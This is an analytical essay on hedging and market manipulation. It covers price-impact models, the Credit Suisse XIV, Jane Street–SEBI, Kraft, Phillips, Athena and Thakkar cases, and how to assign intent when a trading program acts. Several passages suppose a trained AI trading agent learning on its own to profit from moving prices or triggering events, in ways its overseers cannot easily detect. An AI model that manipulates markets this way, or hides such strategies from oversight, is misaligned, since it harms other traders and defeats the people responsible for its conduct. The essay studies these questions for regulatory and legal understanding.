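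The trader in this example followed a formula that ignores price impact, so the result is not evidence that the trader planned it. The example depends on a large purchase in a thin market. Very close to the barrier, a further rise makes the option less valuable, so a seller following the formula would sell shares instead. Some traders avoid the problem by calculating their hedge as if the barrier were slightly higher than it is. Programming an agent to do this would be some evidence that its owner did not want the option to knock out.

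### Kraft and Kühn's mixed strategy

In *Large traders and illiquid options*, Kraft and Kühn (2011) solved the problem of what a large trader should do if it understands its own price impact and has sold a derivative that it cannot easily trade away. Any shares the trader buys as a hedge affect both the value of the hedge and the amount it will owe on the derivative.

In their model, the share price S follows

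dS/S = (μ₀ + μ₁θ) dt + σ dW,

where θ is the amount of money the trader has in the shares, σ is the share's volatility and dW is random noise. The price doesn't jump when the trader buys, as it did in the worked example. Instead, the trader's holding changes the expected growth rate of the price. In what they regard as the typical case, μ₁ is negative, so the share grows more slowly when the trader holds more of it.

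The trader could still remove all its risk, at the same cost as in the standard Black–Scholes model of option pricing, which assumes no price impact. Kraft and Kühn prove that this usually isn't its best choice. It should multiply the hedge implied by its own valuation of the derivative by

1 + μ₁/(ασ² − 2μ₁),

where α measures how much the trader dislikes risk. If ασ² is 0.03 and μ₁ is −0.01, the multiplier is 0.8. Without price impact it is 1, and if μ₁ is positive it is greater than 1, so the trader buys more than a full hedge.

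Kühn and Kraft (2010) explained the intuition in a talk on the same work. Suppose the trader has sold call options and hedges 80% of them. Holding the shares slows their price growth, which costs the trader money on the shares but also reduces what it expects to owe on the options. The two effects cancel out on the hedged 80%. The trader profits on the other 20% because it expects to owe less on those options and has no matching shares to lose money on.

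The trader's orders are hard to label because the shares that protect it also shift the odds in its favour. No single order is the manipulative one. A more risk-averse trader leaves less unhedged, and its strategy approaches the Black–Scholes hedge as its risk aversion grows. But the multiplier falls only to one half as risk aversion approaches zero, so even a trader who barely minds risk still hedges a lot.

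Kraft and Kühn also modelled a market with two large traders, one of whom has sold the derivative to the other. In equilibrium, both hedge completely with equal and opposite trades, so their price impacts cancel and neither gains from changing strategy. The incentive to manipulate therefore depends partly on the counterparty being too small or too poorly informed to respond.

An agent trained to maximise risk-adjusted profit might learn the mixed strategy without anyone describing it, if prices in training responded to its trades. But an overseer who found an agent hedging only 80% of its options could not conclude that it was using the mixed strategy, because firms also hedge less than the textbook amount to save on trading costs. The 2026 paper found that once a model includes trading costs, the best hedge for some call options can be far from the Black–Scholes one.

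That paper also proposes a way to separate hedging from exploiting one's own price impact. It uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything the large trader knows, including the trader's strategy, but trades too little to move the price. The observer's hedge reflects the trader's information but not the trader's ability to move the price. The benchmark is helpful in theory, but it requires an accurate model of price impact.

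### Foreseeing a price move and trading to cause it

A trader can know that its hedge will move a price without hedging in order to move it. That distinction between knowledge and purpose was central to the Second Circuit's decision in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021). The account below follows the investors' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage.

Credit Suisse sold notes called XIV that moved in the opposite direction to VIX futures. Those futures rise when investors expect bigger swings in the US stock market. According to Cohen Milstein's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), written for the investors, the bank hedged by selling VIX futures short, so that it made money on the futures when it owed more on the notes.

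A hedge like this forces the bank to buy futures after they have risen. Suppose it owes $100 on its notes and is short $100 of futures. If futures rise 30%, it owes $70 on the notes, but the short position has grown to $130. The bank has to buy back $60 of futures to make the two match again.

During three bursts of volatility, in 2011, 2015 and 2016, such purchases pushed VIX futures up more than the volatility alone would have. Credit Suisse then offered 5 million more notes in June 2017 and another 16 million in late January 2018, though it had sold only some of the second batch by the following week. On February 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.1%. In the 15 minutes after regular trading closed, the bank bought more than 105,000 VIX futures, about a quarter of the market. Futures nearly doubled that day, although past data suggested a rise of 15–25%.

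The notes dropped from about $73 to just over $4 in those 15 minutes. Their terms let the bank redeem them all after an 80% fall in a day, and it paid investors $5.99 per note. Investors lost about $1.8 billion and estimated that the bank made at least $475 million.

Credit Suisse argued that it had traded openly to manage risk and had warned investors that it would hedge. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit revived the manipulation claim. The appeals court agreed that hedging is generally not manipulative by itself, even when the trades are large and move the price. But the investors also alleged that the bank had issued more notes to make its next round of hedging more destructive. The court wrote that in such a case intent can be "the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation".

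The three earlier episodes are good evidence that the bank foresaw its market impact but weak evidence that it wanted that impact, because any bank that hedged the same notes would have learned to expect it. A week after the 2016 episode, Credit Suisse announced that it might require buyers of new notes to sell it swaps or other hedges. The court took this as evidence that the bank understood the danger, but a bank that wanted to buy fewer futures in the next crisis would do the same.

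The decision to issue more notes is better evidence of purpose, since a bank worried about its impact would normally issue fewer. But the bank might instead have wanted the business and paid too little attention to the risk. That could still be recklessness, which counts under the securities law the investors used. The investors' explanation also only had to be as convincing as the innocent one.

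Knowing the bank's futures position just before 4 p.m. would help much more. If the bank was already short, buying futures back was a normal adjustment to its hedge. If it wasn't, the purchases were not a hedge, because a bank that owes money on these notes already gains when VIX futures rise. The opinion is not entirely consistent about this, because the court describes the bank as routinely short VIX futures but also reads the complaint as alleging that the bank had not hedged much before that afternoon. An investigator would also want to compare the 105,000 contracts with the number the hedge required, but the bank's records were not public.

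Credit Suisse could have profited even if it was fully hedged, although it argued otherwise. The bank would have bought its futures at a series of rising prices, while its debt to the investors depended on the final price. The manufacturer gained from its own impact for the same reason.

Katten's *Second Circuit Opinion Allows Market Manipulation Claims Based on Hedging Activity* (2021), a law firm's commentary, called the court's reasoning a surprising application of earlier guidance and noted that the bank had disclosed its hedging. The concern is fair, but the allegation about extra notes limits how many other hedgers the ruling exposes to manipulation claims. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, Fletcher argues that courts should stop relying on intent for trades on the open market and ask whether the trades harm the market's efficiency and integrity. Courts would then not have to guess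 at a bank's motives, but they could punish a bank for a collapse it foresaw and feared, even if it could not hedge its notes without causing one.

As of March 2026, when the investors filed their latest complaint, no court had decided what Credit Suisse intended. Cohen Milstein's case page, *Set Capital, et al. v. Credit Suisse Group AG, et al*, reports that in February 2025 a judge let the investors pursue the manipulation claim as a group, but not the claim about misleading statements.

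How a trading agent uses its forecasts may show whether it intended to move the price or only foresaw that it would. A well-designed agent should estimate its own price impact to keep trading costs down, so a record of that estimate shows only that the agent foresaw the impact. It would be much more incriminating if the agent counted the expected impact as a gain on another position when it chose the size of its order.

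### Do losing trades give manipulation away?

Ledgerwood and Carpenter focus on uneconomic trades like DiPlacido's, but many innocent trades also lose money. A baker who buys wheat futures at $6 a bushel to protect against a price rise loses a dollar a bushel on them if wheat falls to $5.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure a loss against the best alternative available when the trader placed the order, so that their test doesn't catch the baker. The bank in the opening example would still look suspicious, because it lost about $40,000 by buying 200,000 shares in ten minutes and might have paid less if it had taken all day. It may have accepted that cost because it had just sold the options and didn't want to stay exposed overnight. Ledgerwood and Carpenter recognise that some traders need to buy or sell immediately, so they look for losses that are unusually large or keep recurring. Even recurring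 losses can be innocent if a firm has to adjust its hedge at every close, as an issuer of notes like XIV might.

The criterion also misses some manipulation. Suppose an agent bought units at $90 and sells them at $98 just before settlement, although other traders are bidding $100. Its accounts show a profit of $8 a unit, but it has given up another $2 a unit to push the price down. An investigator has to show that the agent knew about the better bids, which may be easier to do for software than for a person if the firm has saved the market data the agent received.

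Sometimes there is no better price to compare with. If one firm makes nearly all the trades that determine a price index, the average price of its trades is almost the same as the index, so manipulating the index appears to cost almost nothing.

A trader with market power can profit from both its sales and a derivative tied to the same price. KeySpan, an electricity generator, sold capacity in New York and held a swap that paid more when the price of capacity rose. High bids could therefore increase its earnings from both. In 2008 the staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, concluded that the bids were not manipulative because they were neither fraudulent nor uneconomic, and the market's rules allowed them. The Justice Department then brought an antitrust case, and KeySpan agreed to pay $12 million. Ledgerwood and Carpenter argue convincingly that a trade can be profitable by itself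 and still be the trigger for a manipulation.

Unusually high profits don't prove manipulation either. *An empirical investigation of large trader market manipulation in derivatives markets* used records of individual accounts and found that large traders' option positions affected the price of the underlying asset. These traders also earned abnormal profits, and dealers trading for themselves earned the most. According to the study, this is consistent with strategic trading, but better information could also explain some of the profits.

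A test from *SEC v. Masri*, a 2007 case about purchases at the close, is whether the trader would have made the trade without the manipulative intent. When the trader has two motives, the result depends on what counts as "the trade". The manufacturer would have bought 1,000 units anyway, so its purchase as a whole passes. But without the futures, it would probably have bought in small lots during the day and overpaid by about $50 instead of $500. The test works better when investigators apply it to the size, timing and speed of the orders. The manufacturer, or whoever runs its agent, would then have to explain the extra $450, perhaps by showing that the factory's order arrived two minutes before the close.

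## Cases about positions that pay when a price or an event is moved

India's market regulator, SEBI, and Jane Street, a New York firm that trades its own money, also disagree about the size, timing and speed of the firm's orders. SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025), dated July 3, accused the firm of moving an index of bank shares to profit from options on it. SEBI issued the order before hearing Jane Street's side, and its findings are provisional. The National Stock Exchange of India sent the full text to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The text includes enough prices and quantities for outsiders to check parts of both accounts.

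Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Its weekly options paid out according to the average prices of those shares in the last 30 minutes of trading on expiry day. On January 17, 2024, an expiry day, trading in the options was worth 353 times as much as trading in the shares, after adjusting for delta. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. A trader could therefore hold an options position far larger than the trades needed to move the shares, which suits a two-leg scheme where one leg moves the shares and the other profits from the options.

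### January 17, 2024

On 17 January 2024, the Bank Nifty index opened 3.2% down at 46,574 after HDFC Bank, one of its members, reported disappointing results. It was Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options in the 27 months that SEBI, India's securities regulator, examined.

In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of shares and futures in the six largest banks, and the index rose by about 600 points. Over the same minutes it sold call options and bought put options, a combined position that gains when the index falls and was equivalent to selling ₹87.5 billion of the index.

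It kept doing both until 11:47. By then it had bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures, which made it by far the largest net buyer, and it accounted for 15–25% of all trading in most of the shares. Its bearish options position had grown by ₹321 billion, 7.3 times the value of those purchases, to ₹394 billion.

The firm began to sell at 11:49 a.m. The bearish options position peaked at ₹466 billion at about 1:53 p.m. By the close at 3:30 p.m., the firm had sold ₹53.7 billion of bank shares and futures, about ₹10 billion more than it had bought. It had also sold ₹4.3 billion of index futures. The index closed at 46,064.

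| Leg | What Jane Street did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought in the morning, sold from 11:49 | Lost ₹0.62 billion |
| Bank Nifty options | Built a bearish position, then closed it or let it expire | Gained ₹7.35 billion |
| Both | | Gained ₹6.73 billion |

SEBI concluded that Jane Street had cheated option traders twice. Its morning purchases held up the index so that it could sell calls at high prices and buy puts at low ones. Its afternoon sales pushed the index down, which increased the payout on the puts.

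SEBI also treated the ₹0.62 billion loss as a sign that the share trades made no sense on their own. The loss is weak evidence of that, because the index fell 2.4% between 9:22 and the close. Almost anyone who bought bank shares that morning and sold them in the afternoon would have lost money, and Jane Street lost only 1.4% of what it had spent.

### How SEBI measured price impact

SEBI took the price of each Jane Street trade, subtracted the price of the trade just before it, and added up the results. It attributed the rest of the price change to everyone else. Shares in ICICI Bank, for example, fell by ₹6.45 during the morning's buying. SEBI calculated that Jane Street's trades had contributed +₹1,652.85 and the rest of the market −₹1,659.30.

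After weighting the shares, SEBI put Jane Street's impact on the index that morning at +49,048 points and everyone else's at −49,194. The index was at about 47,000, so +49,048 can't be an estimate of how far Jane Street's purchases moved it.

SEBI's method counts the gap between bids and offers repeatedly. Suppose a share has a best bid of ₹100.00 and a best offer of ₹100.05. One firm buys at ₹100.05, someone else sells at ₹100.00, and this happens 1,000 times. The method would give the buyer an impact of +₹50 and the seller −₹50, although the price has not moved.

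The totals show that Jane Street was usually willing to pay the higher price to trade immediately, but a hedger in a hurry would do the same. Jane Street's share of total trading is better evidence that it moved prices, because a firm that accounts for a fifth of the market can rarely buy without raising the price.

A small price impact would have been enough to cover Jane Street's whole loss on the shares. If its purchases raised the index by an average of 0.2% while it was selling ₹321 billion of the index through options, it gained about ₹0.64 billion from better option prices.

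### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street denies manipulation and calls the trades conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). An arbitrageur who finds the same thing selling at two prices buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one, which here would mean buying the bank shares and selling the options.

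The option prices in the order make it possible to check whether such a gap existed. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike price is equivalent to agreeing to buy the index at that price. The level of the index that the options imply is therefore

strike price + call price − put price.

At the end of the first minute of trading, the 47,000 call cost 479.90 and the put cost 144.90, which implies an index of 47,335. The actual index was 46,814.

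| End of minute | Actual index | Level implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

Other strike prices give almost the same levels. The gap was real and was more than 1% of the index. An arbitrageur would have bought bank shares and sold the index through options, as Jane Street did, and the gap would have closed as the two prices moved towards each other.

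These numbers also weaken SEBI's account of the opening minutes. SEBI wrote that the rising index misled option traders into paying inflated prices for calls. But the 47,000 call fell from 479.90 to 308.05 between the first minute and the eighth. The index also made about 240 of its 600-point gain in the first minute, and SEBI's own method attributes most of that minute's rise in HDFC Bank, the largest member, to other traders.

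However, arbitrage does not explain the size of the options position. In a plain arbitrage the two legs are equal, but in those eight minutes Jane Street sold about 15 times as much through options as it bought in the six largest banks. It may not have been able to buy ₹87.5 billion of shares so quickly, and selling overpriced options can be a good trade without a full hedge. But the unhedged part was a bet on a lower index, so the firm had a reason to want the index to fall that an arbitrageur with equal legs doesn't have.

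The firm added another ₹234 billion to its bearish position after 9:22, when the gap had nearly closed. The gap may have reopened later in the morning, but the main text of the order has no option prices for those hours.

The midday selling is even harder to explain. Because the options paid out on average prices from 3:00 to 3:30 p.m., an arbitrageur would normally hold the shares until then and sell them at about the same average. Jane Street started selling three hours earlier and had sold the last of its Punjab National Bank shares by 1:15 p.m.

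In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". This fits the morning, when buying shares offset part of the firm's bearish options position. But selling shares after 11:49 made the firm more exposed to a rise in the index, while its options position was also becoming more bearish. The explanation could hold only if Jane Street had other positions that gained when the index rose. This is possible, because SEBI's exposure figures cover only the options expiring that day.

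### The other twenty days

SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulation on 21 days. On 15 of them, including January 17, it found that the firm had traded shares and futures in one direction and then reversed those trades. Over the 15 days, Jane Street lost ₹2.0 billion on the shares and futures and gained ₹39.1 billion on Bank Nifty options.

The repetition proves little, since an arbitrage program would also repeat its trades. The choice of days is also a problem, because SEBI started with Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options and narrowed them down from there. This would have excluded any days when the firm traded the same way and lost money.

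SEBI alleged that on the remaining six days Jane Street marked the close, meaning it traded late in the day to push the settlement price in its favour. On July 10, 2024, it sold ₹28 billion of shares and futures in the last hour while its bearish options position grew from ₹272 billion to ₹442 billion. It made more than 35% of all trades by value in the stock futures it was selling.

Jane Street's lawyer, Darius Khambata, argued at a hearing in October 2026 that index stocks had risen when the firm sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The order's figures support this for July 10. Eight of the eleven stock futures that Jane Street sold in that hour ended slightly higher than they began, as did the index futures. This does not clear the firm, since prices might have risen further without its selling. But SEBI has to show that they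 would have, and it can't do that with its method of measuring price impact.

The last three days came after the National Stock Exchange, acting on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street on February 6, 2025. The exchange told the firm to avoid large options positions and to stop building up and then reducing positions in major index shares while holding larger opposite positions in options. It wrote that such repeated instances "cannot be considered as coincidence". Jane Street replied twice that month and, according to SEBI, committed to following the rules.

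On May 15, 2025, in roughly the last two hours of trading, Jane Street bought about ₹74 billion of futures on the Nifty, an index of 50 large companies, and on the shares of those companies. Its options position went from a bearish ₹171 billion at the open to a bullish ₹383 billion at the close. SEBI called this a "cynical violation" of the warning. Jane Street had not traded in the share market itself, and SEBI thought this was meant to look like compliance.

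The warning is good evidence that Jane Street knew how its trading looked to the authorities. It is weaker evidence of the firm's purpose, because a firm that believed its arbitrage was lawful might also have carried on. But such a firm would have had strong reason to record why each trade was necessary, so those records should now exist.

SEBI impounded ₹48.4 billion, Jane Street's entire options profit from the 21 days. It did not subtract the firm's losses on shares or estimate how much of the profit came from the firm's own price impact. Such an estimate matters for a day like January 17, when a large bearish position would have made money in a falling market anyway. SEBI also barred the firm from Indian markets until it deposited the money, and later capped the size of index options positions. Jane Street made the deposit and the ban ended on July 18, 2025, but the firm had not resumed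 trading in India by October 2026.

In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related firms over a smaller version of the scheme, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). It accused them of using alternating futures trades to distort prices and trigger options orders that profited them. They chose smaller, less liquid stocks, where moving the price takes less money.

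### The fight over documents

Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which reviews SEBI's decisions. The hearings in September and October 2026 were mostly about which documents SEBI had to hand over, not whether the trades were manipulative.

On September 4 the firm said that two earlier reviews had found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). The exchange finished one in November 2024, and SEBI's surveillance department finished the other that December. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 12 of the 21 days in the order. January 17 is one of those 12, but July 10 and the days after the warning fall outside the period. If the reviews cleared the January trades, SEBI should explain what its later team found that the reviews had not. Khambata asked for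 the complaint that had led SEBI to set up that team.

SEBI's lawyer replied on October 6 that the regulator had already supplied over 10 GB of data, and that Jane Street should explain its trading instead of questioning the investigation. The lawyer said the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could convince SEBI that it had not manipulated the market. The next day the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal obligations, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026).

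Jane Street also wanted order logs showing counterparties, timestamps, prices and quantities. SEBI had removed the counterparties' names, arguing that they were irrelevant because it had not accused anyone of colluding with the firm. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on October 21. SEBI said its investigation was still under way.

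Jane Street has the better argument on most of the logs. Estimating its price impact properly requires knowing which orders were waiting when each of its trades arrived. The traders' names matter less, although they could show whether other arbitrage firms were making the same trades.

Four kinds of evidence would do most to decide between the two accounts:

- **The gap for the whole day.** An arbitrageur should buy shares faster when the options-implied level is far above the index, and slow down when the gap closes. A manipulator would keep buying for as long as it had options to sell.
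- **All the expiry days.** If Jane Street was doing arbitrage, its trades should follow the gap on unprofitable days too, and should reverse direction when options are cheaper than shares.
- **The firm's other positions at 11:49.** These would show whether selling the shares reduced its overall risk or increased it.
- **The rule that set the size of the share orders.** Jane Street's code or trading records may show whether it counted the expected effect on the index as a cost of buying shares or as a gain on its options.

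On the public evidence, arbitrage explains the first few minutes of January 17 better than SEBI's account, but it doesn't explain most of the options position or the early selling. Only Jane Street has the last item on the list, which would be the most direct evidence of purpose.

### Kraft and the wheat it could have used

In the Jane Street case, the options position was much larger than the trades that allegedly moved the price. The CFTC's case against Kraft shows that a position can raise suspicion even when it is no larger than the firm's needs. Kraft's mill in Ohio could have used the wheat covered by the futures Kraft bought, but the CFTC alleged that Kraft bought them to lower the price of physical wheat.

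Kraft relied on its status as a hedger to hold 3,150 wheat futures contracts, above the spot-month limit of 600. A comparison of quantities would have favoured Kraft. The CFTC's evidence of purpose came from internal messages in which staff set out the plan and the market reaction they expected. Even these messages can be read two ways, because a buyer may sensibly choose futures when physical wheat is expensive and also predict that sellers will respond.

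No court decided which reading was right. Kraft and its former parent company agreed in 2019 to pay $16 million in a settlement that included no findings about what Kraft had done. The deal collapsed in a dispute over the CFTC's public statements about it, and the parties settled again in 2022.

### Phillips and the 12.50 trigger

The case of Neil Phillips, who co-founded the London hedge fund Glen Point, was clearer. In 2017 the fund bought an option that would pay $20 million if the price of a dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before early January 2018. During the Christmas holiday, when few people were trading, Phillips had a bank sell about $725 million for rand. The rate dropped just below 12.50, and the option paid out.

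Most derivatives pay a little more for each small move in the price. This option paid $20 million if the rate fell below 12.50 and nothing otherwise, so a small push at the right moment could be worth millions. If Phillips lost 0.1% on the dollars he sold, pushing the rate cost him $725,000. His expected gain was less than $20 million because the rate might have fallen below 12.50 anyway. But even if he thought there was a 60% chance of that, making sure of it was worth about $8 million.

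The size of the sale and the holiday timing were suspicious, but a trader who expected the rand to rise might also have sold dollars that night. Phillips's messages to the bank were more damaging, because he told the bank that he wanted the rate to trade through 12.50. Someone who simply wanted rand would have no reason to aim for a worse price. A jury in New York convicted Phillips of commodities fraud in 2023, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 2025.

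An agent that learned the same strategy might leave no such message. Investigators could still check whether its selling stopped once the rate crossed the trigger, and whether it behaved differently near 12.50 than near similar levels where no option paid out.

### When the trader can cause the event

An event contract pays a fixed amount, often $1, if a stated event happens. The buyer may be able to earn that payment by causing the event, without moving any price.

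In October 2025, people bet about $84,000 on which words would be said on Coinbase's quarterly earnings call. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Armstrong treated it as a joke, and nothing suggests that he had money on the outcome. But a speaker on the call who had bet on those words could have won by saying them.

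If a trader buys N contracts at a price of p dollars each and spends c dollars to make the event happen, the profit is

N(1 − p) − c.

With 100,000 contracts bought at 20 cents, the profit is $80,000 minus c. Saying a word costs nothing however many contracts the speaker holds, whereas moving a market price costs more the further a trader pushes it.

In September 2026 the CFTC warned about contracts on what a particular person will say or do. US law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. A contract on one person's words is hard to reconcile with that rule, because that person can decide the outcome alone, and others can determine it by paying or persuading them.

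Event contracts can also be real hedges. Suppose an importer would lose $2 million if a minister announced a new tariff. Contracts that pay $2 million on the announcement would leave it no better or worse off. If the contracts pay $5 million, the importer gains $3 million from the tariff and has a reason to lobby for it. Comparing the position with the exposure, as with the grain merchant, therefore still works if the exposure is real. A chief executive who bets on the word "blockchain" probably has no loss to hedge.

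Trading records are much less useful here than in the other cases. Jane Street and Phillips had to trade to move a price, and those trades left a record. Someone who causes an event may have made only one ordinary purchase, days earlier. If an AI agent can send emails or publish posts as well as trade, an overseer would have to compare its positions with everything else it did, most of which no exchange can see.

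| Case | Hedge or other reason claimed | Relative size of the legs | Timing | Statements of purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, January 17, 2024 | Index arbitrage; managing delta | Options position grew by 7.3 times the shares and futures bought | Bought in the morning, sold from 11:49 on expiry day | None in the order that mention moving the index | ₹48.4 billion impounded for all 21 days; tribunal's decision on documents reserved in October 2026 |
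| Jane Street, July 10, 2024 | Index arbitrage | Options position at the close about 16 times the sales | Last hour of expiry day | None in the order | Same order |
| Jane Street, May 15, 2025 | Index arbitrage | Options position at the close about 5 times the purchases | Last two hours of expiry day, three months after a warning | None in the order | Same order |
| Kraft, 2011 | Wheat for its mill | Futures equal to about six months' supply | Shortly before the futures expired | Internal messages predicting how sellers would react | Settled in 2019 for $16 million without findings, and again in 2022 |
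| Phillips, 2017 | No hedge | $725 million sold to trigger a $20 million payout | Christmas holiday, shortly before the option expired | Messages naming the 12.50 level | Convicted in 2023; upheld in 2025 |

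## Whose intent, when a program decides

Neil Phillips chose the trade that pushed the rand through 12.50, knew what it was for, and stood trial for it. With a trading agent, those roles can fall to different parties. Suppose a software company trains an agent to increase the value of a trading account. The fund from the opening example buys the agent, connects it to an account that holds futures on 2 million shares, and leaves it running. Ten minutes before the close, the agent buys 200,000 of the shares. An investigator would have four separate questions:

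- **What did the designer mean?** The company wanted a product that makes money, and may never have thought about closing prices.
- **What did the deploying firm know?** The fund may have looked only at monthly returns, or it may have had an alert from the exchange.
- **What was the agent optimising for?** Training favoured whatever raised the account's value, including gains on the futures.
- **Whom does the law hold responsible?** The agent is not a legal person, so a court can only punish the company, the fund or the people who work for them.

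### Athena's last two seconds

When people write a program's strategy themselves, a regulator can answer most of these questions from their messages. Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, paid $1 million in October 2014 to settle the SEC's first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, without admitting or denying the findings.

Nasdaq ends each day with an auction that sets closing prices, and in 2009 it began announcing imbalances between buyers and sellers ten minutes beforehand. If investors wanted to sell 100,000 more shares at the close than others wanted to buy, Athena would offer to buy those shares in the auction and sell the same number in the ordinary market before it. Measured by size, this is a perfect hedge, because the sales offset the purchase share for share.

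The timing made the trades profitable. Suppose Athena sold 60,000 shares at $20.00 without moving the price, then sold 40,000 in the last two seconds and pushed the price down to $19.96. It would get about $19.98 a share for the second batch and buy all 100,000 back at $19.96, for a profit of $3,200. If its sales had not moved the price, it would have made nothing.

Athena called the program for these last-second trades Gravy. According to the SEC (2014), the trades made up over 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares in the seconds before the close from June to December 2009. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave Athena's auction orders priority, and more than 98% of those orders were at least partly filled. A firm that is nearly certain to buy in the auction can safely sell heavily beforehand.

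Lynch reports in *High-Speed Trading Firm Settles with SEC on Manipulation Charges* that Athena replied that its trading had helped meet unprecedented demand for liquidity. This defense has some merit, since someone had to take the other side of the imbalance.

The firm's emails made that explanation hard to believe. According to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014), one manager saw that Gravy had reached only a quarter of its target and had not moved the price, and told colleagues to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". That message is ambiguous, because a hedger who had sold only a quarter of what it needed would also complain. Another email, quoted in Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014), is clearer. Its sender blamed poor prices on having supplied liquidity "with no price impact at all", which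 a firm that only wanted to hedge would normally welcome.

Athena's managers set the strategy and ran it, and Gravy followed their instructions, so nobody had to ask whether the program had a purpose of its own.

### Thakkar and the back of the queue

Jitesh Thakkar, through his company Edge Financial Technologies, charged the British spoofer Navinder Sarao about $24,000 to write a custom program for Sarao's trading strategy.

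When several orders have the same price, exchanges generally fill the earliest first. The CFTC (2018) alleged that a "back-of-book" function kept modifying Sarao's large orders so that they stayed last in line. If Sarao offered 200 contracts behind 500 from other traders and someone then offered ten more, the program would move Sarao's offer behind those ten, so buyers would have to take 510 contracts before reaching it.

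In 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. These were the Justice Department's first spoofing-based charges against someone who wasn't a trader, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). Prosecutors had not charged Coscia's programmer because they thought he hadn't known about any wrongdoing. To convict Thakkar of aiding Sarao, they had to show that he knew or had reason to know how Sarao was using the software, and that he gave substantial help.

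Sarao was the prosecution's main witness, but his testimony also helped the defense. He said that the contract for the software reflected his wish not to have certain orders filled, and that Thakkar knew enough about trading to understand why. But he conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders. Thakkar's lawyers said the function had lawful uses and compared their client to a salesman who sells a phone that is later used in a drug deal.

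During the trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. The jury split 10–2 for acquittal on the other counts, and the government dropped the case in April 2019 (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

In the civil case, the CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar, while Edge, the company he founded, agreed to pay $72,600 and accepted an order finding that it had programmed the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). Prosecutors had failed to prove such knowledge against Thakkar himself. The finding is weak evidence of what anyone at Edge knew, because the company was winding down and had good reason to settle cheaply.

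A function that keeps orders from filling is a fairly strong hint about what its user wants, but ten of the twelve jurors still weren't persuaded. A company that sells an agent trained to make money has much less evidence of what the user wants.

### When nobody chose the strategy

The law has two main ways to hold people responsible for a crime they did not carry out themselves. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), a computer scientist's survey of criminal law, describes the first as covering anyone who uses a tool or an unwitting person to commit a crime, and the second as covering anyone who knowingly helps another person commit one.

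Neither theory works well against the fund. It did not use the agent in order to manipulate the market, and a program can't commit a crime for the fund to assist. Thakkar's prosecutors could point to a person he had allegedly assisted, Sarao, who had pleaded guilty.

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that the problem is worse for offences that depend on the actor's reasons. A death is a harm whatever the killer meant. But if nobody meant to cancel a large order when it was placed, cancelling it was not spoofing, and there is neither a culprit nor an offence.

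One court dealt with a similar difficulty by considering the programmer's state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left its order book almost empty. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set months earlier. Quoine cancelled the trades, saying they rested on a mistake that B2C2 should have known about. As Ashton describes, Singapore's Court of Appeal noted that the program always gave the same output for the same input, so the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. Quoine lost because it could not show that the programmer had set the price to exploit a mistake.

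That approach depends less on the program being predictable than the court's reasoning suggests. A trained agent can also give the same output for the same input once its training stops. The important difference is that B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price, whereas nobody chose the agent's purchase before the close. The agent's programmer could explain the reward and the training data but might be as surprised by the purchase as anyone else.

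Ropes & Gray's lawyers advise firms to document what users intend and to audit their algorithms regularly. A written goal such as "keep our exposure near zero" would be useful evidence, because buying 200,000 shares on top of a large bullish position contradicts it. A goal such as "make money" would be less useful, because it is consistent with almost any trade.

### Attributing the agent's conduct to the firm

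The US Commodity Exchange Act treats what an employee or other agent does in the course of the job as the firm's own act. In September 2025, for example, the CFTC ordered trader Brett Falloon and Flatiron Futures Traders to pay a joint $200,000 penalty for spoofing, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025). But a rule that attributes an employee's intent to the firm is of little use if no employee had that intent.

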